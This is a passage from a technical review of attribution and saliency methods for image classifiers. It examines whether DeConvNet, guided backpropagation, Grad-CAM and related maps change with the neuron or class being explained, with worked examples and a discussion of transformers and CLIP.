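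This diagnosis is milder than Fong and Vedaldi's, since an unreported definition is easier to fix than a missing one. It fits integrated gradients and Shapley values well. But even with a complete report of the baseline and the path, a reader cannot tell from the scores whether raising a feature would raise the output. The survey also wrongly presents Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. Integrated gradients and SHAP do satisfy the theorem's requirements, and the result concerns what one can infer from their scores.

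*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has since given a proof closer to the survey's description. It shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order). If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either, so a ranking that stays the same for all those models must be wrong about some of them. This limits how well one ranking can describe many models, and it would hold even if everyone agreed on what importance means for a single model.

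*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), another survey, has one short section on input attribution and is mostly about the internal mechanisms of networks. It presents the disputes over saliency maps as a precursor to later ones about attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different words. It also reports continuing calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can falsify and reproduce, much as Leavitt and Morcos asked of research on saliency methods in 2020.

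The premise that most methods never define importance is true of DeConvNet and guided backpropagation, whose rules at the ReLU correspond to no stated property of the model. It is partly true of LRP, which fixes the total to divide up but gives little reason for dividing it one way rather than another. It is false of the gradient, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values. The evidence that methods give different maps for the same prediction is solid, although some of those differences are between methods that measure different things. The premise about checking a map by its appearance is the strongest, because none of the replies depends on denying it.

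A gradient map supports a definite claim about the effect of very small changes to the input, and an integrated gradients map supports a definite claim about how to divide up the difference in output between the image and a particular baseline. Neither map supports a claim about what the network would do if a region of the image were missing. A guided backpropagation map supports no definite claim until experiments establish what its bright regions have in common.

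## Whether the map changes with the neuron being explained

Comparing two neurons' maps for the same photograph is one way to find out what the bright regions depend on. A method's selectivity is how much its map changes from one neuron to another. If a neuron that responds to dog faces and one that responds to wheels get the same map, the map cannot show how the two neurons differ.

A different property, foreground selectivity, is how well a map separates the main object in a photograph from its background. A program that ignored the network and outlined the largest object in every picture would have excellent foreground selectivity but no selectivity for neurons.

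The distinction matters because Zeiler and Fergus mainly used DeConvNet to study what individual channels respond to. For each channel, they found the nine images that activated it most and made a DeConvNet picture from each. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine images seemed to have little in common, but the pictures showed grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the channel responds to grass and not to the objects in front of it. Their conclusion assumes that another channel would not also have produced pictures of grass from the same nine images. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether such pictures depend on the neuron at all.

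### The two inputs of a reversed network

Mahendran and Vedaldi treat DeConvNet, the gradient and their relatives as one network run in reverse. Each forward layer turns its input x into an output y and leaves a record r. The matching reversed layer takes a signal ŷ from above, together with the record, and returns a signal x̂ of the same shape as x:

forward: x → (y, r)

reversed: (ŷ, r) → x̂

Chaining the reversed layers gives a map M(e, r). The selector e is a list with a 1 for the neuron under study and a 0 for every other neuron in its layer, and r now stands for all the layers' records. A record could hold all of x, but Mahendran and Vedaldi keep only the bottleneck information: a mask of the active units for each ReLU layer, the switches for each pooling layer, and nothing for a convolutional layer.

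With the weights fixed, the photograph can affect the map only through r. The three-pixel example shows how unequally e and r can influence the map. Its first image, (1, 1, −1), left the third unit inactive. A second image, (−1, 1, 1), makes the first unit inactive instead. The table gives each method's map, rescaled so that its largest absolute value is 1.

| Method | First image, y₁ | First image, y₂ | Second image, y₁ | Second image, y₂ |
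|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −0.5, 0) | (0.33, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 0.17) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| DeConvNet | (1, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5) |

The gradient map changes with both the image and the output being explained. The guided backpropagation map changes only with the image. The DeConvNet map changes with neither, because DeConvNet does not use the ReLU masks and this network has no pooling switches.

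In real studies the two influences are hard to separate because researchers choose a photograph that strongly excites the neuron. The photograph determines r, so r already depends indirectly on the neuron. The resulting picture can therefore look characteristic of the neuron even if the selector contributed almost nothing.

Mahendran and Vedaldi built eight reversed networks from three yes-or-no choices: whether to return pooled values to the switches or to the centre of each window, whether to apply the ReLU mask, and whether to zero negative values in the backward signal. With switches, the mask alone gives the gradient, which they call SaliNet. Zeroing negative values alone gives DeConvNet, and doing both gives a hybrid, DeSaliNet, which has the same rule at the ReLU as guided backpropagation.

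On a photograph of a trilobite, only the reversed networks that zeroed negative values reproduced the edges of the object. The switches mattered less, since the hybrid that returned values to the centre of each window looked, if anything, crisper than DeConvNet with its switches. Much of the detail that makes these pictures persuasive therefore comes from zeroing negative values, a rule that is the same for every neuron.

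### Swapping the selector

For the main experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, on a photograph of a house and kept the bottleneck information fixed. They started the backward pass from two layers. One was pool5, the last pooling layer, where each neuron covers part of the picture, and the other was fc8, which holds the class scores. For each layer they used three selectors:

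- the most active neuron;
- a second neuron, drawn at random from those that did not give a blank picture;
- a random positive mixture of all the neurons.

The pictures barely differed, least of all in the deeper layer. This was true of DeConvNet, DeSaliNet and SaliNet, and so of the true gradient as well as the modified methods. (AlexNet also has normalization layers, which SaliNet differentiates and the other two skip, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this had little effect.)

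The mixture is especially informative for the gradient, whose backward pass is linear in the selector:

M(a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + …, r) = a₁M(e₁, r) + a₂M(e₂, r) + …

At fc8, the map for the mixture is therefore a weighted sum of the maps for all 1,000 classes. If that sum looks like the map for one class, the classes must share most of what is visible in that map. A mixture of positive and negative weights would have been a harder test, because the shared part could then cancel.

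Two details of the set-up bias the comparison towards similar pictures. Leaving out neurons with blank pictures is sensible, but it removes the cases where the map would have changed most. Each printed picture was also rescaled by its own range of values, so readers can compare the patterns but not their strength.

Similar maps may also be correct. The scores for "tabby" and "Persian cat" probably depend on many of the same pixels, so a faithful method should give them similar maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi did not check, for instance by occlusion, which pixels each neuron depended on, so their experiment does not prove any single map wrong. Still, it would be surprising if a random neuron and a random mixture of the whole layer depended on the same fine pattern as the most active neuron. Even an accurate picture is no use for characterizing a neuron, as Zeiler and Fergus aimed to do, if it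 fits every neuron in the layer.

The grass channel may still respond to grass, since all nine photographs contained some and Zeiler and Fergus had selected them because they excited that channel. But this evidence comes from the choice of photographs. To know whether DeConvNet added anything, one would need a comparison with other channels.

Pictures from different layers do differ in extent. A pool5 picture fades out towards its sides, while an fc8 picture fills the frame. Mahendran and Vedaldi examined this fading in VGG-16, a deeper network with 16 layers of weights. When they rescaled a DeSaliNet picture from its last pooling layer, a faint signal appeared far beyond the visible patch. They then removed all the bottleneck information and replaced the filter weights in the backward pass with random numbers. The extent of the response stayed much the same, so it comes from the architecture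 and not from the photograph or anything the network had learned. The fading is therefore not evidence that a pool5 neuron picks out a particular part of the object. It plausibly occurs because overlapping filters connect a neuron to the middle of its field by more routes than to the edges.

This also weakens the occlusion check that Zeiler and Fergus offered in support of DeConvNet. The chosen neuron's position in its grid already gives the approximate region before the backward pass begins, so covering that region could lower the activity even if the pattern drawn inside it had nothing to do with the channel.

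The selector test covers two late layers, and DeConvNet has been useful in an early one. Its pictures can reveal a fault that affects a whole layer even if they cannot be used to distinguish the layer's neurons. Zeiler and Fergus noticed artefacts in second-layer pictures of a network like AlexNet and traced them to first-layer filters that moved four pixels at a time. They reduced the step to two pixels and the filter width from 11 pixels to 7. The correct class was then missing from the network's top five guesses for 16.5 per cent of images, down from 18.1 per cent.

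### What the masks and switches contain

Zeiler and Fergus had noted that the switches are specific to the input image, so a DeConvNet picture resembles a small piece of it. To measure how much of the image the masks and switches record, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained further networks to reconstruct a photograph from a classifier's output, with the masks, the switches or both as extra information.

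Using both records reduced the reconstruction error on new images by 15 per cent compared with switches alone and by 46 per cent compared with masks alone. The error with switches alone was therefore about 36 per cent lower than with masks alone, so the switches contain more of the information needed to rebuild the photograph, although the masks did more to sharpen the trilobite pictures. The two findings are compatible because a trained inverse network can learn to use any information in the records, while DeConvNet and DeSaliNet follow fixed rules. The errors measure how much information the records contain, not how much of it reaches a map.

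Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the bottleneck information to phase in a Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. In one dimension, each wave has the form

A cos(ωx + θ)

where A is the amplitude, ω the frequency and θ the phase. Adding Δθ to the phase shifts the wave by −Δθ/ω, and adding π reverses its sign. If one keeps the phases of a photograph but replaces all the amplitudes with random numbers, the edges in the photograph remain recognizable.

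In a reversed network, the switches record where the activations were, much as phase fixes where the crests of a wave lie. Zeroing negative values preserves the sign of the signal, because activations after a ReLU are never negative. The selector resembles the amplitudes, and replacing it with random positive numbers leaves the edges in place. The analogy suits DeConvNet and DeSaliNet better than the gradient, which lets negative signals through and does not reproduce the edges. It makes the selector test's result less surprising but does not prove that the selector must have little effect.

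### Outlining an object without explaining a neuron

Simonyan and colleagues had shown that the gradient of a class score tends to be large on the object, which seems to conflict with the finding that the choice of class neuron hardly matters. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconcile the two results by attributing the object's outline to r, the information saved from the forward pass. In their examples, SaliNet and DeSaliNet emphasized whatever foreground object the network had detected, regardless of the class neuron chosen.

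They measured foreground selectivity on 4,276 photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, in which people had outlined the main object. For each photograph, they ran the reversed network from the class channel with the highest activation and passed the map to GrabCut, a program that uses colour to extend a rough selection to a whole object. They scored the result by the percentage of pixels labelled correctly and by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area the two cover together. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same blurred central blob for every photograph.

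| Map given to GrabCut | IoU, AlexNet | IoU, VGG-16 | Correct pixels, AlexNet | Correct pixels, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaliNet (gradient) | 57.07 | 56.33 | 82.82 | 82.45 |
| DeSaliNet | 55.57 | 56.25 | 82.31 | 83.29 |
| DeConvNet | 48.26 | 48.16 | 75.85 | 76.52 |
| Central blob (no network) | 46.27 | 46.27 | 78.97 | 78.97 |

SaliNet with AlexNet came within 0.3 points of the IoU of an earlier system by Guillaumin and colleagues, which was trained on 60,000 images with boxes drawn around the objects. Some of this result is due to GrabCut, which reached 46 per cent IoU when it started from a blob that does not depend on the photograph. SaliNet's gain of about 11 points over the blob better measures what the gradient map contributed. DeConvNet gained only 2 points of IoU and labelled fewer pixels correctly than the blob did.

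DeConvNet uses the switches but not the masks, so Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that foreground selectivity requires the masks as well. This is probably because the deep units of a trained classifier are active mostly where the image contains patterns that distinguish classes, and these patterns tend to lie on objects. Blocking the signal at inactive units then removes much of the background, whichever neuron the backward pass started from.

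None of these scores measures selectivity for neurons. The segmentation test used one selector per photograph, so a map that depended on r alone, M(e, r) = g(r), could score just as well. This is a practical concern because only 215 of the 445 object categories in the test were among the 1,000 that the networks had learned to name. The networks have no class neuron for objects in the other 230 categories, so a map that outlines one of these objects is formally an explanation of the score for a different category.

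### Why activation maximization escapes the objection

Activation maximization also uses the gradient to study a neuron, but it builds a new image instead of marking an existing one. For a class score S, Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image I that maximizes

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and the constant λ sets how strongly to penalize extreme ones. They began with an image of zeros, the average of their training data. A basic version of the search repeats the step

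I ← I + η(∂S/∂I − 2λI)

where η is a small step size.

Other versions start from random noise. Either way, the first masks and switches don't come from a photograph chosen to excite the neuron. Each step changes the image, and the next forward pass computes new masks and switches. If two searches start from the same image and use the same settings, any difference between the final images must come from the choice of neuron.

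Simonyan and colleagues obtained different images for different classes. If the gradient did not depend on the selector at all, every search from the same starting image would produce the same image. The gradient must therefore contain some information about the neuron, even if the maps for a photograph of a house look alike.

Activation maximization shows what raises a neuron's activation in general, but not which part of a given photograph raised it, so it does not replace an attribution map. Zeiler and Fergus also object that it needs a carefully chosen starting point and gives no information about the neuron's invariances, the changes to an image that leave its response the same.

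### Later tests on more images and other networks

The 2016 selectivity result rests on people looking at maps of a few photographs, made using two networks that are now old. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020), which Vedaldi co-wrote, calls this evidence qualitative and introduces a score for the correlation between maps for different classes.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already repeated the comparison for class scores on VGG-16. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the DeConvNet and guided backpropagation maps for randomly chosen classes were almost the same as those for the top class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they then drew two classes at random and computed the distance between the two maps (the square root of the summed squared differences). The average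 distance was small for both methods. On ResNet-50, a residual network, whose extra connections let signals skip layers, the maps of the cat also changed little with the class, but they had a grid-like texture.

The plain gradient gave the opposite of its 2016 result. Its maps of the cat changed greatly with the class, and its average distance over the 10,000 photographs was much larger than that of the other two methods. Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi for observing this sensitivity earlier, but the 2016 paper reports that SaliNet's pictures barely differed either.

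The findings may conflict partly because the papers measure change differently. Take two maps of eight pixels, (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), for an image whose object fills the left half. They share no bright pixel, so after scaling to equal length they are as far apart as two maps without negative values can be. Averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels turns both into (½, ½, 0, 0). Gradient maps are noisy, so two of them could cover the same object and might look alike to a viewer while differing in nearly every pixel. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Nie and colleagues also saw the change by eye. The papers used different networks and photographs too, so comparing both measures on the same maps would help settle the question.

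*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) comes closest to repeating the selector test quantitatively. Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass at a chosen layer from random positive and negative values and measured how closely the resulting signals aligned as they moved toward the input. They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. Using 200 photographs with both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, they found that DeConvNet, guided backpropagation and several other modified backpropagation methods largely ignore the later layers. The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. Sixt and colleagues do not extend the criticism to the gradient.

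The case against DeConvNet and guided backpropagation is therefore much stronger than it was in 2016, while the case against the gradient is in doubt. Most of the newer evidence concerns class scores. Starting the backward pass from random values in a hidden layer tests whether the pass preserves differences, but those values don't represent particular channels, such as the one that seemed to respond to grass.

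These experiments all used convolutional networks with ReLU units, so their results may not hold for transformers, the networks behind most current language models. Many transformers use smooth activation functions, whose slope depends on the exact input. The record for such a unit is therefore a number rather than a mark for active or inactive, so the bottleneck information can hold more about the input. The gradient is still well defined, but its selectivity in transformers has to be measured separately.

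## Whether the map changes with the class being explained

Most users of an image classifier care about its classes, not its hidden neurons. If a network tells cats from dogs by looking at different pixels, a good method should give "cat" and "dog" different maps of the same photograph. Rebuffi and colleagues put a number on this. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and used VGG-16 to compute two maps of each, one for the class with the highest predicted probability and one for the class with the lowest. For a photograph labelled "fence", those classes were the Cardigan Welsh corgi and the black widow spider. They enlarged both maps to the size of the photograph and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

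ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pixels and dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's ranks in the two maps. The score runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for unrelated orders, to −1 for the reverse order.

Backpropagation methods can stop at any layer, so they repeated the measurement at several depths. Guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation scored close to 1 at every layer. Contrastive excitation backpropagation came closest to 0. Three methods that sum signed values over the channels scored below 0: the summed gradient, Grad-CAM and linear approximation (gradient times input applied to a hidden layer).

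This test is lenient because it compares the two classes that the network rates furthest apart. A method that ranks the pixels almost identically for a corgi and a spider is unlikely to distinguish between two breeds of dog.

### Why the target is zero, and what a negative score means

Rebuffi and colleagues want a score of 0 because the least probable class is not in the picture. They expect its map to be uninformative and so to have no systematic relation to the map of the top class. They attribute the negative scores to opposing relationships the network has learned between the two classes. In a sum over channels, evidence against a class can outweigh evidence for it.

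The correlation between two classes' maps can depend on how the attribution method treats signs. Suppose four regions of a photograph contribute (3, 1, −2, 0) to the corgi score and (−3, −1, 2, 0) to the spider score. If the method keeps the signs, the rank correlation between the maps is −1. If it discards them, both maps become (3, 1, 2, 0) and the correlation is 1.

The negative score may be correct. If hiding the corgi's face lowers the corgi score by 3 and raises the spider score by 3, faithful signed maps for the two classes should be opposites, and a method that scored 0 would be wrong about at least one class. So distance from 0 is a poor measure of error for signed maps.

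This justification does not apply to excitation backpropagation, which counts only positive contributions. Its score near 1 would be correct only if, consistently across photographs, the weak evidence for a spider lay in the same places, ranked in the same order, as the strong evidence for a corgi.

### Why Grad-CAM loses the class in earlier layers

Rebuffi and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and to earlier layers, which have finer grids. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, with "tiger cat" as the target, only the last convolutional layer gave a meaningful map. For most ResNet-50 layers other than the last, the brightest point of the map landed on the named object less often than the centre of the picture did.

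They trace the failure to the averaging step. Let xᵤ be the list of channel activations at position u, and gᵤ the list of slopes of the class score with respect to those activations. Then

linear approximation: M(u) = gᵤ · xᵤ

Grad-CAM: M(u) = relu( ḡ · xᵤ ), where ḡ is the average of gᵤ over all positions

The backward pass produces a separate slope for each channel at each position. For the class "cat", a channel's slope can be positive on the cat and negative on the dog. Grad-CAM averages each channel's slopes over all positions and uses that average as the channel's weight everywhere. Two positions with the same activations therefore get the same score, whatever the class. Choosing another class changes only the channel weights, so the map can separate the cat from the dog only if some channels respond differently to the two animals.

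For example, an early channel that responds to fur might have an activation of 1 on both the cat and the dog. Each pair below gives the value on the cat first, then on the dog.

| Class explained | Slopes | Linear approximation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Dog | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The slopes distinguish the animals perfectly, but averaging them removes the distinction. Now suppose a later layer has one channel active only on the cat and another only on the dog. If the average slopes for "cat" are 2 and −1, Grad-CAM gives (2, 0), and for "dog" it gives (0, 2).

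Two findings support this account. Rebuffi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of each layer and found that accuracy generally rose with depth, so earlier activations carry less usable information about the class. Linear approximation, which uses the same activations and slopes as Grad-CAM but doesn't average the slopes, also gave reasonable maps across the layers of VGG-16 in their examples. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer feeds a step that averages each channel over all positions, so the slopes are the same at every position in a channel and Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging them.

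### Subtracting what the classes share

One remedy is to cancel whatever part of the map does not depend on the class. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, show a photograph of an elephant and a zebra in which the ordinary excitation map for "elephant" also marks the zebra. The contrastive version, which subtracts a second pass with the signs of the last layer's weights reversed, treats that pass as coming from an imaginary "non-elephant" output:

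C = p · (P₁ − P̄₁) · P₂ · … · Pₙ₋₁

Here p selects the class, P₁ and P̄₁ are the rules for distributing the signal from the real and the imaginary output, and the other factors are the rules for the layers below. When a neuron receives equal shares from both outputs, the shares cancel. The method then sets negative values in the final map to zero. In the elephant example, the zebra largely disappeared from the map.

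The improvement also appeared in the pointing game, which counts how often a map's brightest point falls on the named object. Zhang and colleagues classed photographs as hard if that object was small and at least one other kind of object was present. On the hard photographs from PASCAL VOC, a public image collection, contrast raised accuracy from 60.4 to 72.3 per cent with the convolutional network GoogLeNet. DeConvNet improved from 49.4 to 67.7 per cent. This suggests that DeConvNet's class maps contain some information about the class, which a much larger shared component normally hides.

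The plain gradient did not improve, because reversing the weights reverses the sign of every slope. The method then takes absolute values, so the two maps are identical and their difference is zero.

Contrast also has a drawback, because the map then tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object. When Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 57.0 per cent with contrast and 38.7 per cent without.

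The imaginary output is the negation of one class rather than a real competing class, which limits how well contrast can separate classes. In the three-pixel network, the ordinary excitation pass sends everything to pixel 1 for both outputs, and the reversed pass sends everything to pixel 2 for both. The difference is (1, −1, 0) for each output, so the contrastive map is still the same for y₁ and y₂.

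Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, subtract the maps of the actual competitors. They begin with a linear classifier in which the map for class t gives feature i the value wᵢᵗxᵢ. Adding the same amount δ to the weight of feature i in every class raises all the scores by δxᵢ. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so no probability changes, yet the map's value for that feature changes by δxᵢ. Their weighted contrast removes the common part:

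Mᵢ(t) − Σₛ αₛ Mᵢ(s), with αₛ = P(s) / (1 − P(t))

The sum runs over all classes s other than t, so likely competitors count most. For gradients this is the same, up to a constant factor, as explaining the probability instead of the score, because

∂P(t)/∂xᵢ = P(t)(1 − P(t)) · [ ∂S(t)/∂xᵢ − Σₛ αₛ ∂S(s)/∂xᵢ ]

Simonyan and colleagues avoided the probability because it depends on the other classes. But someone who asks why the network chose this class over another is asking about that dependence. In the three-pixel network, the gradient maps are (2, −1, 0) for y₁ and (1, −3, 0) for y₂, and their difference is (1, 2, 0). Pixel 2 lowers both scores, but it lowers y₂ more, so it is the strongest evidence for y₁ over y₂.

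Wang and Wang give the example of a photograph of a black-footed albatross. Their network assigned that species a probability of 0.221 and the northern fulmar 0.731. The Grad-CAM maps for both species highlighted the bird. Blurring the pixels that the albatross map marked as negative should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell to 0.013. When they used the contrastive map instead, it rose to 0.835.

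They repeated the test on five collections of similar-looking classes: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They used only photographs whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. For the birds, this second class initially had an average of 29 per cent of the top two classes' combined probability. When they kept only the pixels that the map marked as positive for the second class and blurred the rest, its share rose to 41 per cent with ordinary Grad-CAM and 78 per cent with the contrastive version.

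Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, reproduced the pattern for birds, with 46 and 76 per cent. They consider this unsurprising, since a map of the probability should do better in a test that measures probability. They found that the advantage mostly disappears when one class dominates. In photographs whose second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive pixels left the top class with a probability of 98 per cent under either method.

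### Taking a training step before drawing the map

Rebuffi and colleagues propose a different remedy, meta-saliency, which alters the network slightly before computing the map. Let θ stand for all the weights and ℓ for the training error when the class being explained counts as the correct answer. One small training step gives new weights

θ′ = θ − 2ε ∇ℓ(θ)

and any backpropagation method can then produce its map from θ′. They used ε = 0.001.

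The formula comes from asking how each position contributes to the error after a training step:

ℓ(θ − ε∇ℓ(θ)) ≈ ℓ(θ) − ε‖∇ℓ(θ)‖²

Differentiating the right-hand side requires second derivatives, which one can estimate by comparing the gradients at θ and a nearby point. If that point is θ′, two terms cancel and only ∇ℓ(θ′) remains. The procedure takes one extra forward and backward pass.

For nearly every method, meta-saliency weakened the correlation between the maps for the most and least probable classes. Rebuffi and colleagues had predicted this because they expected a step towards a class absent from the photograph to "destroy" the informativeness of its map. In their examples, the map for the least probable class did look more random afterwards.

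The slope of the error with respect to the class scores is P(c) − 1 for the chosen class c and P(k) for every other class k. These values are close to zero when the network is sure of c, and large when it has almost ruled c out. The step therefore tends to disturb the network much more for the spider than for the corgi. This larger disturbance could make the map less similar, and so pass the test, without revealing anything about spiders. Giving both steps the same length, and comparing them with a step in a random direction, would show how much of the effect is due to the class. It is also unclear what the map describes, since θ′ is no longer the network that made the prediction.

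Some evidence suggests that the step does more than add noise. In *NormGrad*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019) tried an earlier version on the photograph of the cat and the dog, using a method that multiplies the overall size of the activations by that of the slopes at each position. The map for "tiger cat" marked both animals without the step but concentrated on the cat with it. A step in the opposite direction brought out the dog. On three photographs without a strong competing class, the step changed little. These results are encouraging, but they come from only four photographs.

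### When similar maps are correct

Two classes can depend on the same pixels, as "tabby" and "Persian cat" probably do, so similar maps can still be informative. Suppose a dog's head, body and ears contribute (4, 2, 1) to the score for "malamute" and (4, 2, 0.5) to the score for "husky". The two maps are both correct, and their rank correlation is 1. Subtracting one from the other gives (0, 0, 0.5), which shows that only the ears distinguish the breeds, but neither map shows this clearly by itself. The albatross and fulmar maps may be similar for the same reason, since Wang and Wang say that both scores rely on the bird.

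Objects that usually appear together raise the same problem. Zhang and colleagues count their map for "sink" as a failure because it marked the faucet. But if the network learned to recognize sinks partly by their faucets, the map was faithful, and the maps for "sink" and "faucet" should be similar. When their map for "father" mostly marked the child in the picture, they instead interpreted this as reflecting what the classifier had learned.

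A fairer test would first measure how differently the class scores depend on each region of the image. One could hide each region in turn, as in occlusion, and record how much each class score drops. If the drops are nearly the same for two classes, their maps should be alike. A method fails the test only if its maps are alike even though the drops differ. Photographs of a cat beside a dog are useful because hiding the cat should lower the score for "cat" much more than the score for "dog". The drops depend on how one hides a region, but the same choice applies to both classes.

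Choosing two classes that are both present in the photograph also avoids the difficulty with the spider. A photograph without a spider may have no correct map of where the evidence of a spider is. It does have a correct map of which pixels raise or lower the spider score, and that map may well involve the dog. The target of 0 suits only the first kind of map.

Noise is a problem even with well-chosen classes. A program that returned random dots would score about 0, the best possible result. More generally, if two identical maps have variance V and each receives independent noise of variance N, their ordinary correlation falls from 1 to

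V / (V + N)

Noise alone can make two maps correlate poorly. If two copies of the same map each have independent noise added, they correlate at 0.5 when the noise has the same variance as the map, and at 0.1 when it has nine times the variance. To test whether noise explains a low correlation between maps for different classes, one can compute two maps for the same class from slightly altered copies of the photograph. If maps for different classes correlate at 0.1 and repeated maps for one class also correlate at 0.1, the class has made no measurable difference. If the repeated maps correlate at 0.9, the class has changed the map. Noise probably doesn't explain the low correlation for contrastive excitation backpropagation, because noise would not have made the method better at pointing to the named object.

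### Text prompts and transformers

Vision-language models such as CLIP have no fixed list of classes. They turn a photograph and a written prompt into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and score the match by the cosine of the angle between them. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, report that attribution maps for these models often mark a prominent object even when the prompt names something else. For example, a map may mark a dog when the prompt is "cat".

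They explain this with a short derivation. Let a and b be the embeddings of "dog" and "cat", each of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Then b = cos θ · a + b⊥, where b⊥ is the part of b at right angles to a. If the map is linear in the prompt's embedding, it follows that

M(cat) = cos θ · M(dog) + M(b⊥)

The "cat" map therefore contains a scaled copy of the "dog" map, unless the last term cancels it. This overlap is typical, since the cosine averaged 0.59 across all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names and never fell below 0.09.

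Bilgiç and colleagues treat the copy as a hallucination and remove it by replacing b with the part that is at right angles to a list of distracting concepts. But the model's own score is also linear in b, so it splits in the same way:

S(cat) = cos θ · S(dog) + S(b⊥)

A photograph of a dog gets part of its "cat" score by matching "dog", so a map for "cat" that marks the dog may be faithful to a model that has not fully separated the two concepts. The corrected map is cleaner, but it explains the score for a different prompt from the one entered.

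*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. The VGG-16 correlations are therefore a weak guide to how the same methods behave on transformers.

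One of the 13, attention rollout, cannot be class-sensitive at all. It multiplies together the matrices Aₗ that record how much each patch draws on the others in layer l:

Rₗ = ½ (Aₗ + I) Rₗ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix. No class appears in the formula, so every class gets the same map and the correlation between any two is exactly 1. Nishankar and colleagues found rollout consistently stable but poor at locating objects. Their benchmark measures faithfulness, localization, robustness, complexity and computing time, and has no separate measure of class sensitivity.

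Weighting the attention by the gradient of a class score makes the map depend on the class. Eriksson and colleagues did this with ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, which they had trained further on photographs of food. In one photograph, the map for one class marked the rice and the map for another marked the noodles. Grad-CAM mostly gave maps that seemed unrelated to the picture. Eriksson and colleagues suspect this is because a transformer does not have to keep information about a patch at that patch's position. They show only a few example pictures and do not report a correlation over many photographs.

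A class-sensitivity score averaged over many photographs could also mislead, because a method might work for animals and fail for furniture. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) questions whether the last-layer features of vision transformers line up with the prediction as they do in convolutional networks. It reports patterns that differ between models and, in the transformer DINOv2, between animals and other classes. It would therefore be better to report the score separately for each group of classes.

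*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) comes closer to the comparison needed in the cat-and-dog case. It uses a photograph of both animals, for which ViT-B/16 gives scores of 8.14 for "basenji", a breed of dog, and 7.59 for "Siamese cat". The test keeps the patches that a map ranks highest and fills in the rest from a substitute image for which the two classes score within 0.01 of each other. Keeping the top 2 per cent of the paper's own map for the dog was enough to make "basenji" the leading class. Because the test uses only one photograph and the method learns its scores by optimizing the same objective, the paper claims only that the algorithm also runs on vision transformers. Repeating the test with the map for "Siamese cat" would show whether the method can also identify the evidence for the cat.

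## Why maps for different outputs come out alike

Guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation ranked the pixels of 1,000 photographs almost identically for the most and the least probable class. A pattern this regular probably comes from the arithmetic of the backward pass. Researchers have found two ways this arithmetic can lose information about the class, and a third mechanism that could make even true gradients look alike for different classes.

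### A random network that redraws the photograph

Nie and colleagues began with a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU, and a layer that turns the activations into class scores. If yⱼ is the image patch at position j, wᵢ a filter, and Vᵢⱼ(k) the weight that connects this filter and position to class k, the score is

S(k) = Σᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼ(k) · relu(wᵢ · yⱼ)

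All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. The theorem states that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image for every class k.

The proof is short. At patch j, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that were active, each multiplied by its weight to class k if that weight is positive. With many filters, the sum is close to N times its average value. Since V and w are independent, that average is the product of two simpler ones:

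average of relu(V) = c/√(2π)

average of w, counting inactive filters as zero = (c/√(2π)) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖

The first is the same positive number for every class, so the result doesn't depend on the class. The second points in the direction of the patch itself, so putting all the overlapping patches back in place gives the photograph. This is exact only if all patches have the same length ‖yⱼ‖. Otherwise, the faint patches become stronger than they were.

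*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) illustrates the geometry with a patch of two pixels and eight filters. If the filters have length 1 and point in directions 45 degrees apart, and the patch is (1, 0), then the active filters are (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). They add up to (2.41, 0), which points in the same direction as the patch. All eight filters add up to zero.

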